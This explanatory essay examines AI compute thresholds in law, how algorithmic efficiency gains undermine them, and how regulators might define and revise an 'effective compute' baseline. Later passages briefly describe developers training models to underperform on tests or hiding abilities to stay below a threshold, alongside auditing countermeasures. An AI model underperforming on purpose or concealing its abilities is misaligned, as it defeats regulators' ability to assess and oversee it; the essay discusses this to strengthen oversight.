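# Agreed baselines for AI training efficiency, and how to revise them as methods become standard practice

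## Why a compute threshold might need an efficiency baseline

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, several governments have used it to decide which models come under special legal duties. If training a model takes more than a set number of operations, called a compute threshold, the developer must notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities or report serious incidents, depending on the law.

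As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed compute threshold tends to correspond to a more capable model over time. One proposed correction is an efficiency baseline, an agreed measure based on a fixed reference training method. A regulator could use it to convert the operations a developer actually used into the number the reference method would have needed to reach the same capability.

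### Counting the operations

Training a language model adjusts its parameters, a very large set of numbers, as the model processes text. The text is split into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares total compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a separate quantity, measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, state that an Nvidia A100, a common chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, carries out about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10,000 A100s would need about a year to reach 10^26 FLOP.

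For a language model there is a shortcut that needs no hardware records:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six counts the operations that each training token requires per parameter, about two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens thus needs 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports the same figure for a model of that size, from the European Commission's (2025) guidance on its AI law. The guidance also allows an estimate from hardware use. Size alone is a poor guide to compute, since one of the guidance's examples is a model with only 1 billion parameters that ran for 370,000 chip-hours and used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, almost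 nine times as much as the larger model.

There is less agreement on what to count toward the total. Developers usually train a model in one long main run (pre-training), then refine it with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (post-training). In 2024, Heim and Koessler favored counting only pre-training, partly because post-training usually added only around 1% to the total. Reinforcement learning has since taken up a large share of some models' training compute. The recitals of the EU's AI Act also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

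### Why regulators count compute

The case for using compute rests on scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and that performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute therefore gives only a rough idea of what a model can do.

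A compute threshold has practical advantages that better measures lack. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. As Heim and Koessler point out, a cloud provider can check the figure without learning the developer's trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also exempts small firms and universities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that measuring dangerous abilities directly, as some critics propose, would require expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that foreseeably pose no risk. On this view, the threshold is a filter that picks out models for closer examination, and that examination determines what the developer must do.

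The two best-known thresholds fit that description fairly well. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the US government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That figure was meant to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined technical conditions, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high-impact capabilities" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code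 of practice*, and must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. By the count in Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, around 20 models appeared to exceed the EU threshold at the end of 2024, and no known model exceeded the US one.

### The efficiency loophole

Suppose one developer can train a model with a quarter of the operations its rivals need. With 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it can match a rival's model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The two models pose much the same risks, but under the 2023 order only the rival would have had to report.

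Efficiency gains can weaken a threshold without anyone intending it. Heim and Koessler describe these gains as a gradual progression of techniques rather than active circumvention, and they expect the link between a given threshold and a given level of risk to weaken slowly. "Slowly" is relative, since research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds* puts the gain at the equivalent of doubling the compute budget about every nine months. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay, argues that developers would cut compute even without a law because it costs money, and that a threshold gives them another reason to do so. The essay contrasts this with banking law, which it says can safely tie extra scrutiny to a bank's size because banks want to grow. Its main example is a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with roughly one eighteenth of the parameters. The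 example is suggestive, but it gives no ratio of compute, and parameters are only one factor in the formula above.

Some techniques save compute by drawing on earlier work that the compute count may leave out. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for a saving of up to about ten times from distillation. They also propose an allowance of 20–76% for model expansion, which enlarges a trained model instead of starting afresh. They concede that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure such savings. They correct for each technique separately, but always to estimate the same quantity, "adjusted compute", which is the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch.

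Leading developers keep their compute figures secret, so until recently the loophole had mostly been inferred. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), published by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms as well as more compute. McCandlish also said that reliance on the 10^26 line had left a 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

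McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). That rules out the easiest objection, which is that the figure omitted this compute. But Vladimir Nesov observes in a reply to the post that the word "most" in the statement means Anthropic's largest models could have used more. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), published two days before McCandlish spoke, also puts leading models at about 10^27. A developer's account of its own training runs deserves more weight than a round number for the whole industry, but both can be true if developers differ enough in efficiency or if the largest models used far more compute than the rest.

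### A threshold that adjusts for efficiency

Under the proposed remedy, a regulator first chooses a capability level above which models pose enough risk to justify a report, then estimates how much compute a baseline method would need to reach it. If the estimate is 10^26 FLOP, that becomes the threshold for developers who use baseline methods. A developer with better methods must also report if its model reaches the same capability with less compute.

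A developer reports when its effective compute, *C* × *g*, exceeds the threshold *T*. Here *C* is the compute the developer used, and *g* is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the baseline method would have needed for the same performance.

An example with three hypothetical developers shows what the adjustment does. Alder trains a model with baseline methods and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Birch uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a method five times as efficient, so its effective compute is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cedar also uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but with baseline methods. An unadjusted threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers only Alder. Lowering it to 10^25 FLOP would cover all three, including Cedar, whose model is by far the weakest. Only the adjusted threshold covers Alder and Birch but not Cedar.

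Adjusting for efficiency makes the measurement harder. *C* comes from records or a short formula, but finding *g* requires estimating what would have happened with a method the developer did not use, and the regulator would want that estimate before training ends. Heim and Koessler accept that effective compute is a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but judge it much harder to measure.

The idea has two further inherent difficulties, and the first is agreeing on the baseline. If the regulator had picked a reference method twice as efficient, Birch's gain would be 2.5 instead of 5, its effective compute would fall to 7.5 × 10^25, and it would have nothing to report. Developers would therefore have a strong incentive to argue over the choice, and they know far more about their own methods than a regulator does.

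A baseline can also become outdated. Birch's advanced method may be standard practice in two years. By then, no serious developer will use the old baseline method, and the regulator will want to replace it. But if the regulator makes Birch's method the new baseline and keeps *T* at 10^26, Birch's gain drops to 1 and its model falls below the threshold, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Whether a simple line is enough

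There is a sensible reply to all this: keep the simple rule. Complicated rules are harder to enforce, and a reporting duty need not track a fixed level of capability in the first place. If its purpose is to show regulators the most powerful models of the day, a raw compute threshold will do, so long as those are also the models that take the most compute. (A threshold meant to hold capability down for many years is another matter. Even an adjusted one might only slow progress unless governments also restricted the production of chips.)

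In 2024 the condition seemed reliable. Transformer wrote that frontier language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute. McCandlish's statement makes the condition less reliable, but does not by itself show that a baseline is necessary, because a regulator can also respond to better methods by lowering the threshold. Anthropic has recommended this since June 2026, with a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

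David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold this low would cover developers of less capable systems, and that smaller firms would find the costs harder to absorb. Cedar has the same complaint. A revenue test can partly address it by exempting small companies, but it doesn't help a large company with a weak model.

The disagreement is about how much developers differ in efficiency at any one time. If they all improve together, a regulator can lower the raw compute threshold every year or so and needs no baseline. If some are far ahead, equally capable models can fall on opposite sides of any raw threshold. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to 凤凰网, though McCandlish acknowledged that the company cannot see their data. Outsiders are even less able to compare developers' efficiency.

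### No regulator has yet tried it

As of early December 2026, no regulator is known to have adopted an efficiency baseline. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) lists thresholds that are all in raw compute: 10^25 FLOP in the EU, and 10^26 in California and New York. California also has a revenue test, with its heaviest duties falling on developers with more than $500 million a year in revenue, according to the National Law Review. The federal government has moved away from compute altogether. Under the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a model's status in a voluntary scheme depends on a classified benchmark of its hacking abilities.

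The closest legislation has come to a baseline is an abandoned draft of California's Senate Bill 1047. The May 2024 version, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, covered models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to perform as well, on common benchmarks, as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". A developer using more efficient methods in 2027 would therefore have had its model compared with what was possible in 2024. The legislature replaced this wording with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations and a cost test of $100 million, and the governor vetoed the bill. The draft had specified a year and, loosely, a way to measure performance, but not a training method, and in 2024, as now, different developers would have produced quite different models with 10^26 operations.

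## What an agreed baseline algorithm must specify

The gain *g* is undefined without a reference method, which California's abandoned draft lacked. It also depends on several other choices, and two regulators who made those choices differently could get values of *g* for the same model that differ by a factor of ten or more.

### The gain as a function of compute

The idea of effective compute is older than the laws that might use it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used it to combine two trends in a single graph, the growing compute of the largest training runs and the improving efficiency of algorithms. The compute-equivalent gain comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare techniques that improve a model after its main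 training run, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Researchers had reported the benefits on different tests and in different units, so Davidson and colleagues converted each benefit into compute, in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute *C* and without the technique, and record its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute and with the technique, and record its performance.
3. Estimate *C′*, the compute that would bring a model without the technique up to the second level.
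4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" includes no experiments of its own, so many of its figures are lower bounds from published results. For example, Toolformer is a fairly small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. On those tests, the gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

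This procedure gives one number for one amount of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain as a function instead. If A is the reference method and B is the better one, then *f*(*C*) is the number that makes this statement true:

method B with compute *C* / *f*(*C*) performs as well as method A with compute *C*

Here *C* is the compute used by the reference method, not by the developer. A developer that uses *C* / *f*(*C*) of compute on method B has an effective compute of *C*, its raw compute multiplied by the gain *f*(*C*), as in the previous section. To apply a threshold *T*, a regulator needs only the value *f*(*T*), because developers using method B must report once their raw compute exceeds *T* / *f*(*T*).

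Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains the function with a graph of capability against compute, in which each method is a line. If the lines for methods A and B are parallel, B needs the same fraction of A's compute at every level of capability, so a single multiplier is enough. If B's line is steeper, the gain grows with compute.

### Two methods that drift apart

A worked example shows how much this can matter. A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token. Some of that error is irreducible, because text is partly unpredictable, and the rest falls as compute grows. Suppose the reducible loss of each method follows a simple power law:

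method A: (*C* / 10^20)^−0.05

method B: (*C* / 10^20)^−0.06

These exponents are invented for the illustration. The methods tie at 10^20 FLOP, and B slowly pulls ahead. To find the gain, set B's loss at compute *C* / *f* equal to A's loss at compute *C*:

(*C* / (*f* × 10^20))^−0.06 = (*C* / 10^20)^−0.05

Solving for *f* gives

*f*(*C*) = (*C* / 10^20)^(1/6)

The gain from B is 1 at 10^20 FLOP, about 3.2 at 10^23 and 10 at 10^26. Below 10^20 it is less than 1, so B would look like the worse method in a small enough test. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, says many real innovations behave like this, with small or even negative benefits in small training runs. Controlled experiments have found at least one large example.

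Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. Since *f*(10^26) is 10, developers using method B should report any model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP of raw compute. But a regulator that measured the gain in a test at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold, would find a gain of only 3.2 and set the reporting trigger at 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer could then train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and not report it, although its effective compute would be about 3.7 times the threshold.

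The two published definitions also give different gains on these curves. Davidson and colleagues hold the developer's compute fixed and ask how much more the reference would need, which gives a gain of about 16 for method B at 10^26 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues hold the reference's compute fixed, which gives a gain of 10 for the same method at 10^26 FLOP. Both are correct, so anyone writing a rule about "the gain at 10^26 FLOP" has to specify whether that figure is the developer's compute or the reference's.

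### The choices behind the number

Gundlach and colleagues compared several methods on very small models, and their main recipe lists two dozen settings, which gives an idea of the detail a baseline requires. The table groups the most important settings under the choices a regulator would face.

| Choice | What Gundlach and colleagues used |
|---|---|
| Architecture | A standard transformer, the usual design for language models, with a fixed ratio of width to depth |
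| Optimizer | AdamW, with a set schedule for the size of its adjustments |
| Data and tokenizer | C4, a public collection of web text, and GPT-2's tokenizer with 50,257 tokens |
| Model size and data | 40 training tokens per parameter |
| Performance measure | Loss on 500,000 tokens of held-out text |
| Reference scale | Curves fitted to runs from 10^16 FLOP upward |
| Post-training | None |
| Tuning | Eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes |

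The reference architecture affects both the size of the gain and whether it seems to grow. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, transformers that use only part of their network for each token, trained with more compute each year. They estimate that the gain would grow by about 63% a year against an LSTM, a type of network that predates the transformer, but that the same models' gain against an ordinary transformer would stay at a factor of about 2. If a very old reference's performance levels off below that of the newer method, no amount of compute will close the gap, and the gain is undefined.

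An architecture's performance also depends on how well someone has tuned its settings, such as the learning rate, which is the size of the adjustments that the optimizer makes to the parameters. Gundlach and colleagues began with a published LSTM recipe that included dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. In a test on a small LSTM, with the learning rate tuned in both cases, the loss was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. A regulator that had followed the published recipe would have had a weaker reference, and every other method would have looked more efficient.

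Tuning can always continue, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that undiscovered "golden" settings could shrink the gaps they measured. A regulator would be safer defining the reference by a written recipe and a stated amount of tuning than by the best result the architecture could achieve. Otherwise, anyone who found better settings for the old method would immediately lower every developer's gain, and developers near the threshold would have good reason to look for such settings.

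"A transformer trained with 10^26 FLOP" is not yet a baseline, because it doesn't specify how to split the compute between model size and data, and that split can greatly affect the result. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that size and data should grow at about the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla after the model they trained with it. By Gundlach and colleagues' formulas, a developer with 10^26 FLOP would train a model of about 34 trillion parameters on half a trillion tokens under the older rule, and one of about 330 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens under the newer rule. If the newer rule is right, it would match the older one's result with roughly 1/130 of the compute, though that figure extrapolates far beyond the runs behind either rule.

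The data may account for more of the gain than the method does. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and better recipes to using 3.7 times as much. If the reference method could use each developer's own data, comparisons with the baseline would leave out the gain from better data. A fixed reference dataset must be large enough for the reference run. By the formulas above, a run at 10^26 FLOP would need about 50 trillion tokens, far more than academic experiments use.

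Loss is the easiest performance measure to apply, but only if every model is measured on the same text. OpenAI has published losses for 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the company measured all of them on one fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. That works well for tracking one company's progress, but other developers can't run their models on a private codebase.

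Even when models are tested on the same text, differences between their tokenizers can distort the comparison. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits on AI development based partly on perplexity, which is loss expressed on a different scale. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, replied that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so comparing perplexity directly makes Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes of text rather than tokens removes this distortion.

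Post-training is harder to deal with. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. An efficiency gain calculated from pretraining loss would not count that improvement.

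Scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, do reflect post-training, so a baseline that uses them must also specify a post-training recipe for the reference method. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI method for training models to follow instructions, gave the same improvement on a test of instruction following as multiplying training compute by more than 3,900. The equivalent multiple was more than 130 on some other language tests, and many showed no gain. If the reference were a model with no post-training and the test were instruction following, a model with InstructGPT's gain would reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with less than 3 × 10^22 FLOP of actual training compute. That is less than half the compute of the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the previous section, which is not a frontier model.

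The rule must also fix the test conditions, because a model's effective compute depends partly on how much computation the examiner lets it use to answer. Davidson and colleagues found that asking a model to think step by step, which requires no extra training, improved results on many benchmarks as much as multiplying its training compute by more than 9. Letting a model write 100 solutions and submit the best was equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark, and used about 200 times the usual computation to run the model.

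### The case against effective compute

Thomas Larsen, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that people often use the term "effective FLOP" without specifying the date, scale or benchmark it refers to. He grants that raw compute is an imperfect measure, but objects that the multiplier meant to correct it is ambiguous. The multiplier varies with the benchmark. Perplexity, a common choice, doesn't improve when a developer adds step-by-step reasoning or software that turns the model into an agent, even if the model becomes much more useful.

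The multiplier also varies with scale. Larsen imagines that LSTMs stop improving at some size. Switching to transformers could then count as a millionfold gain in effective compute, even though the actual difference in capability was small. The gain becomes undefined for the same reason once the reference has levelled off completely. He also expects effective compute to fit future systems badly. If a new kind of model reasons better but recalls fewer facts, it is unclear how much compute the old method would need to match it. He complains that AI companies' safety policies relied on the term without clearly defining it.

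Larsen would rather use benchmark scores directly. A company could, for example, run thorough safety tests after every five-point rise on a simple benchmark instead of after every doubling of effective compute. He acknowledges that developers can manipulate a benchmark more easily than a count of operations. But effective compute also depends on a benchmark, so a developer could make its model do badly on the chosen test and then say that its effective compute had not grown.

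Heim and Koessler reach a similar conclusion from the regulator's side. They argue that effective compute can track risk only as well as the performance measure behind it. Loss is easy to measure and improves smoothly with compute, but it may be a poor measure of what a model can do in the world. If so, effective compute based on loss would be about as good a guide to risk as raw compute, though it would appear better. Benchmarks of dangerous abilities are closer to the risk, but they cost more to run and their scores can jump suddenly.

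Heim and Koessler also object that nobody had agreed on which measure of effective compute to use, or when in a model's development to apply it. A developer has to test the finished model to learn its effective compute, and forecasts of performance are unreliable. Outsiders would need more confidential information to check the figure, and publishing it could show rivals how far a company's algorithms had advanced. Companies could also choose favorable tests or train a model to underperform on them. Heim and Koessler considered the measure suitable for companies' internal use, but in 2024 they advised regulators not to use it yet.

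### What a complete specification would settle

Several of these objections are about vagueness, and a regulator could answer them with a convention that specifies the reference recipe, the dataset, the tests, the testing conditions and the scale. That would make the definition of "effective compute" unambiguous, but its usefulness would still depend mainly on the performance measure.

Heim and Koessler suggest that, with more research, effective compute could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, based on "a nominal basket of benchmarks". They don't develop the idea, but the comparison with economic statistics is helpful. A basket covers many abilities, so a technique that helps with only one of them affects the result less. And because different abilities tend to appear at different scales, a combined score should rise more smoothly than its parts.

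The baseline must also specify how to combine results from different benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that cleaning a set of scientific training data produced a gain of about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks. If the second figure is taken as exactly 67, the ordinary average of the two is 36 and the geometric mean is 18. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, developers would have to start reporting at 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP under the ordinary average and 5.5 × 10^24 under the geometric mean. The benchmarks also need weights. Giving mathematics more weight than knowledge of biology is a judgment about which abilities are dangerous, and the regulator cannot settle it by technical convention. Once the best models get nearly every question in the basket right, their scores no longer show how much compute they are worth.

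Scale is easier to specify, because the relevant scale is the threshold itself. But a reference run that large would be very expensive, so a regulator would more likely run the reference method at several smaller scales and extrapolate. Small errors in the fitted curve grow quickly at larger scales. In the two-curve example, if method A's exponent were 0.048 instead of 0.05, the gain at 10^26 would be 16 instead of 10. If everyone used the same agreed curve, such an error might put the threshold at a somewhat different level of capability than the regulator intended, but equally capable models would still be treated equally.

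A published curve would also make it much easier to find a finished model's effective compute. A regulator could test the model and look up the compute at which the reference method gets the same score, without knowing the developer's method or even its raw compute. This largely answers the objection about confidential information, though the regulator would still need access to the model. Public disclosure would still help competitors. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. If a company published its raw compute as well, competitors could work out its efficiency.

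But if effective compute is only a value looked up from a score, Larsen's alternative becomes hard to reject. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP of effective compute would be another name for a particular score, so the law could state the score instead. Converting a finished model's score into compute adds no information. The conversion does connect the rule to existing laws, which already use FLOP, and it lets developers estimate before training whether a planned model will exceed the threshold.

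No convention prevents a developer from making its model look weak. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A developer could build an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z, which would make its perplexity on ordinary text infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but subtler ones are possible, and in some cases it may be unclear whether a developer has cheated or just changed its tokenizer. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the developer has hidden. They also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing every frontier developer. Despite their criticisms, they would support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party adjudicated it, which is a more favorable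 view of a fixed measure than Larsen's earlier post suggests.

A better definition does least to answer the objection about timing. If a law requires notice before training, developers have to forecast effective compute, and the obvious method is to multiply the planned compute by the gain of their last model. In the two-curve example, a developer whose last model had a gain of 3.2 and who planned a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would expect an effective compute of 9.5 × 10^25, just under the threshold. The true figure would be almost four times that. Several test runs at increasing sizes would show that the gain was growing. A regulator could also require notice whenever a forecast came within, say, a factor of five of the threshold, and then test the finished model. That would catch most mistakes, but, like lowering a raw compute threshold, it would also cover developers whose models turn out to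 be well below the line.

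## What happens to a threshold when its baseline is revised

Even if a regulator specifies a baseline carefully, it will eventually want a newer reference method, because developers will stop using the old one and engineers will forget how to tune it. Rebasing means replacing the reference method and restating the threshold in the new units. If the regulator replaces the method without restating the threshold, a technical update changes whom the law covers.

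### The arithmetic of rebasing

Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, measured against a reference method from 2026. By 2028 there is a method four times as efficient at every scale. A developer using it reaches the threshold with 10^26 / 4, or 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of raw compute. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

Once nearly everyone uses the 2028 method, the regulator makes it the new reference, and its gain becomes 1. If the legal threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP, developers using that method now have to report only when their raw compute exceeds it. A model trained with that much compute on the 2028 method is as capable as one trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP on the 2026 method, so the rule has become four times looser without a vote. If the regulator does the same in 2030 with a method four times as efficient as the 2028 one, the rule will be sixteen times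 looser than the original.

To hold capability constant, the regulator has to restate 10^26 as 2.5 × 10^25 at the first revision and as 6.25 × 10^24 at the second.

| Reference method | Threshold that holds capability constant | Threshold if the number is left alone | What the unchanged number would be worth on the 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2028 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |
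| 2030 | 6.25 × 10^24 | 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |

The opposite mistake would make the rule four times too strict. If the regulator restates the threshold as 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP but developers keep multiplying their compute by the old gain of 4, they will start reporting at 6.25 × 10^24 FLOP.

Two years between revisions may be too long. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and at that rate a fourfold gain takes about 15 months. Published estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. At 60 times a year, a fourfold gain takes about four months.

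Environmental law provides an example of a conversion factor changing under a fixed threshold. US facilities report their greenhouse gas emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, calculated by multiplying the tons of each gas by a factor for its warming effect. EPA's fact sheet *Revisions of Global Warming Potential Values for the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2024) describes an update of those factors to match newer science. The 25,000-ton threshold did not change. Facilities whose recalculated emissions rose above the threshold had to comply from January 2025 and submit a first report by the end of March 2026, while those whose emissions fell below it could eventually leave the program. In September 2025, EPA proposed ending the program's obligations altogether for 46 categories of source. Warming factors could be revised up or down,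 but a newer AI reference method will almost always be more efficient than the old one, so forgetting to restate the threshold will almost always loosen the rule.

The loosening is a mistake if the threshold is meant to mark a fixed level of danger, but some loosening is appropriate if the threshold is meant to identify the most powerful models of the day. Heim and Koessler think the EU's AI Act arguably has the second aim, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and gives no date for the comparison. A regulator with that aim could update the baseline to each new standard method and keep the threshold number the same. The rule would then work as a raw compute threshold for developers using standard methods, and the adjustment would affect only developers whose methods were ahead of or behind the standard. This rule is defensible, but it differs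 from the one in the first row of the table.

### Why one factor is not enough

In the example above, the newer method was four times as efficient at every scale, so dividing by 4 was correct for any threshold. When the gain depends on scale, each threshold needs its own factor.

Some proposals have several thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes one, by Moës and Ryan, that would place increasing requirements on general-purpose models from 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP, with a possible prohibition above 10^26. Suppose a regulator adopted those tiers and then moved its baseline from method A to method B from the previous section's two-curve example, where B's gain rises from 1 at 10^20 FLOP to 10 at 10^26.

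| Original tier | Gain at that tier | Correct restated tier | Tier if everything is divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1.5 | 6.8 × 10^20 | 10^20 |
| 10^23 | 3.2 | 3.2 × 10^22 | 10^22 |
| 10^26 | 10 | 10^25 | 10^25 |

Dividing every tier's threshold by 10 is right for the top tier but badly wrong for the bottom one. The two methods perform equally at 10^20 FLOP, so the bottom tier would begin at a tenth of the effective compute its drafters chose. Most of the developers wrongly caught by it would be small.

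Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. A regulator replacing an LSTM reference with a transformer would therefore need a factor almost four times as large for a threshold set at the lower loss. The gain from changing the optimizer looked about the same at every scale they tested, so a single factor would be enough for that change.

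Even for one threshold, the right factor may be very uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses published results to estimate the transformer's gain over earlier architectures at a factor of 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. A regulator using 7.2 would restate a threshold of 10^26 as 1.4 × 10^25, but the ends of the interval give 3.0 × 10^25 and 2.2 × 10^24. Many developers could fall between those last two thresholds.

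Some thresholds need their own baseline as well as their own factor. President Biden's 2023 order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. A new reference method for language models does not help restate that threshold.

### A fixed base or a chain

Statistical offices have a similar problem with price indexes. They measure inflation by tracking the cost of a basket of goods, which slowly stops resembling what people buy. The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter of the international standard for national accounts, explains that the old weights given to each good eventually become too irrelevant to use. Statisticians then calculate the index with both old and new weights for an overlapping period and use the ratio of the two results, called a linking coefficient, to join the old and new series.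 Repeating this at every update produces a chained index.

An AI regulator could link two reference methods in much the same way:

1. Run the old and new methods at several overlapping scales and fit a curve to each.
2. Find the old method's performance at the current threshold.
3. Find how much compute the new method needs for the same performance, and make that the new threshold.

The alternative is a fixed base, which the regulator never changes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* mentions a proposal of this kind, which would index effective compute to a particular year, much as economists adjust for inflation. A law might refer to 10^25 FLOP of "2023-level effective compute". With the year in the label, anyone who combined a threshold in 2023 units with a gain in 2026 units could see that they didn't match. The article objects that indexing would still miss changes in risk, such as those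 from better protective measures.

A fixed baseline needs no restating, but each new comparison spans a longer period than the last. By 2030 the regulator would have to estimate, almost entirely by extrapolation, how much compute a 2023 method would need to match a model far beyond any trained with it. In a chain of baselines, each link compares methods only a year or two apart, which engineers can still run and tune properly.

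The disadvantage is that errors accumulate. If the regulator overestimates every gain by 25%, the threshold will be about three times too low after five links. A less obvious error comes from measuring a gain at the wrong scale. Suppose the two-curve example also includes a method C, with an exponent of −0.07 and the same performance as the others at 10^20 FLOP. The original threshold of 10^26 FLOP on method A becomes 10^25 on method B. At 10^25, C's gain over B is 5.2, so the total gain over A is 10 × 5.2 = 52, the same as in a direct comparison of C with A. If the regulator instead measured the second link at 10^26, the number in the original law, it would find a gain of 7.2 and a total of 72, and would set the threshold at 1.4 × 10^24 instead of 1.9 × 10^24. Each link also has to compare complete training recipes, because the gains from separate techniques don't always multiply when a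 developer combines them.

The draft UN chapter finds that chaining works well when prices and quantities move steadily in one direction, and badly when they fluctuate and reverse. AI training is therefore a good candidate for chaining, since developers seldom return to less efficient methods. The performance measure is more likely to cause trouble. If the regulator replaces its benchmarks along with its reference, one link may show a fourfold gain on the old benchmarks and the next a fourfold gain on the new ones. Multiplying them gives 16, which is not the gain on either set of benchmarks. A regulator could reduce this problem by changing the benchmarks and the reference at separate revisions.

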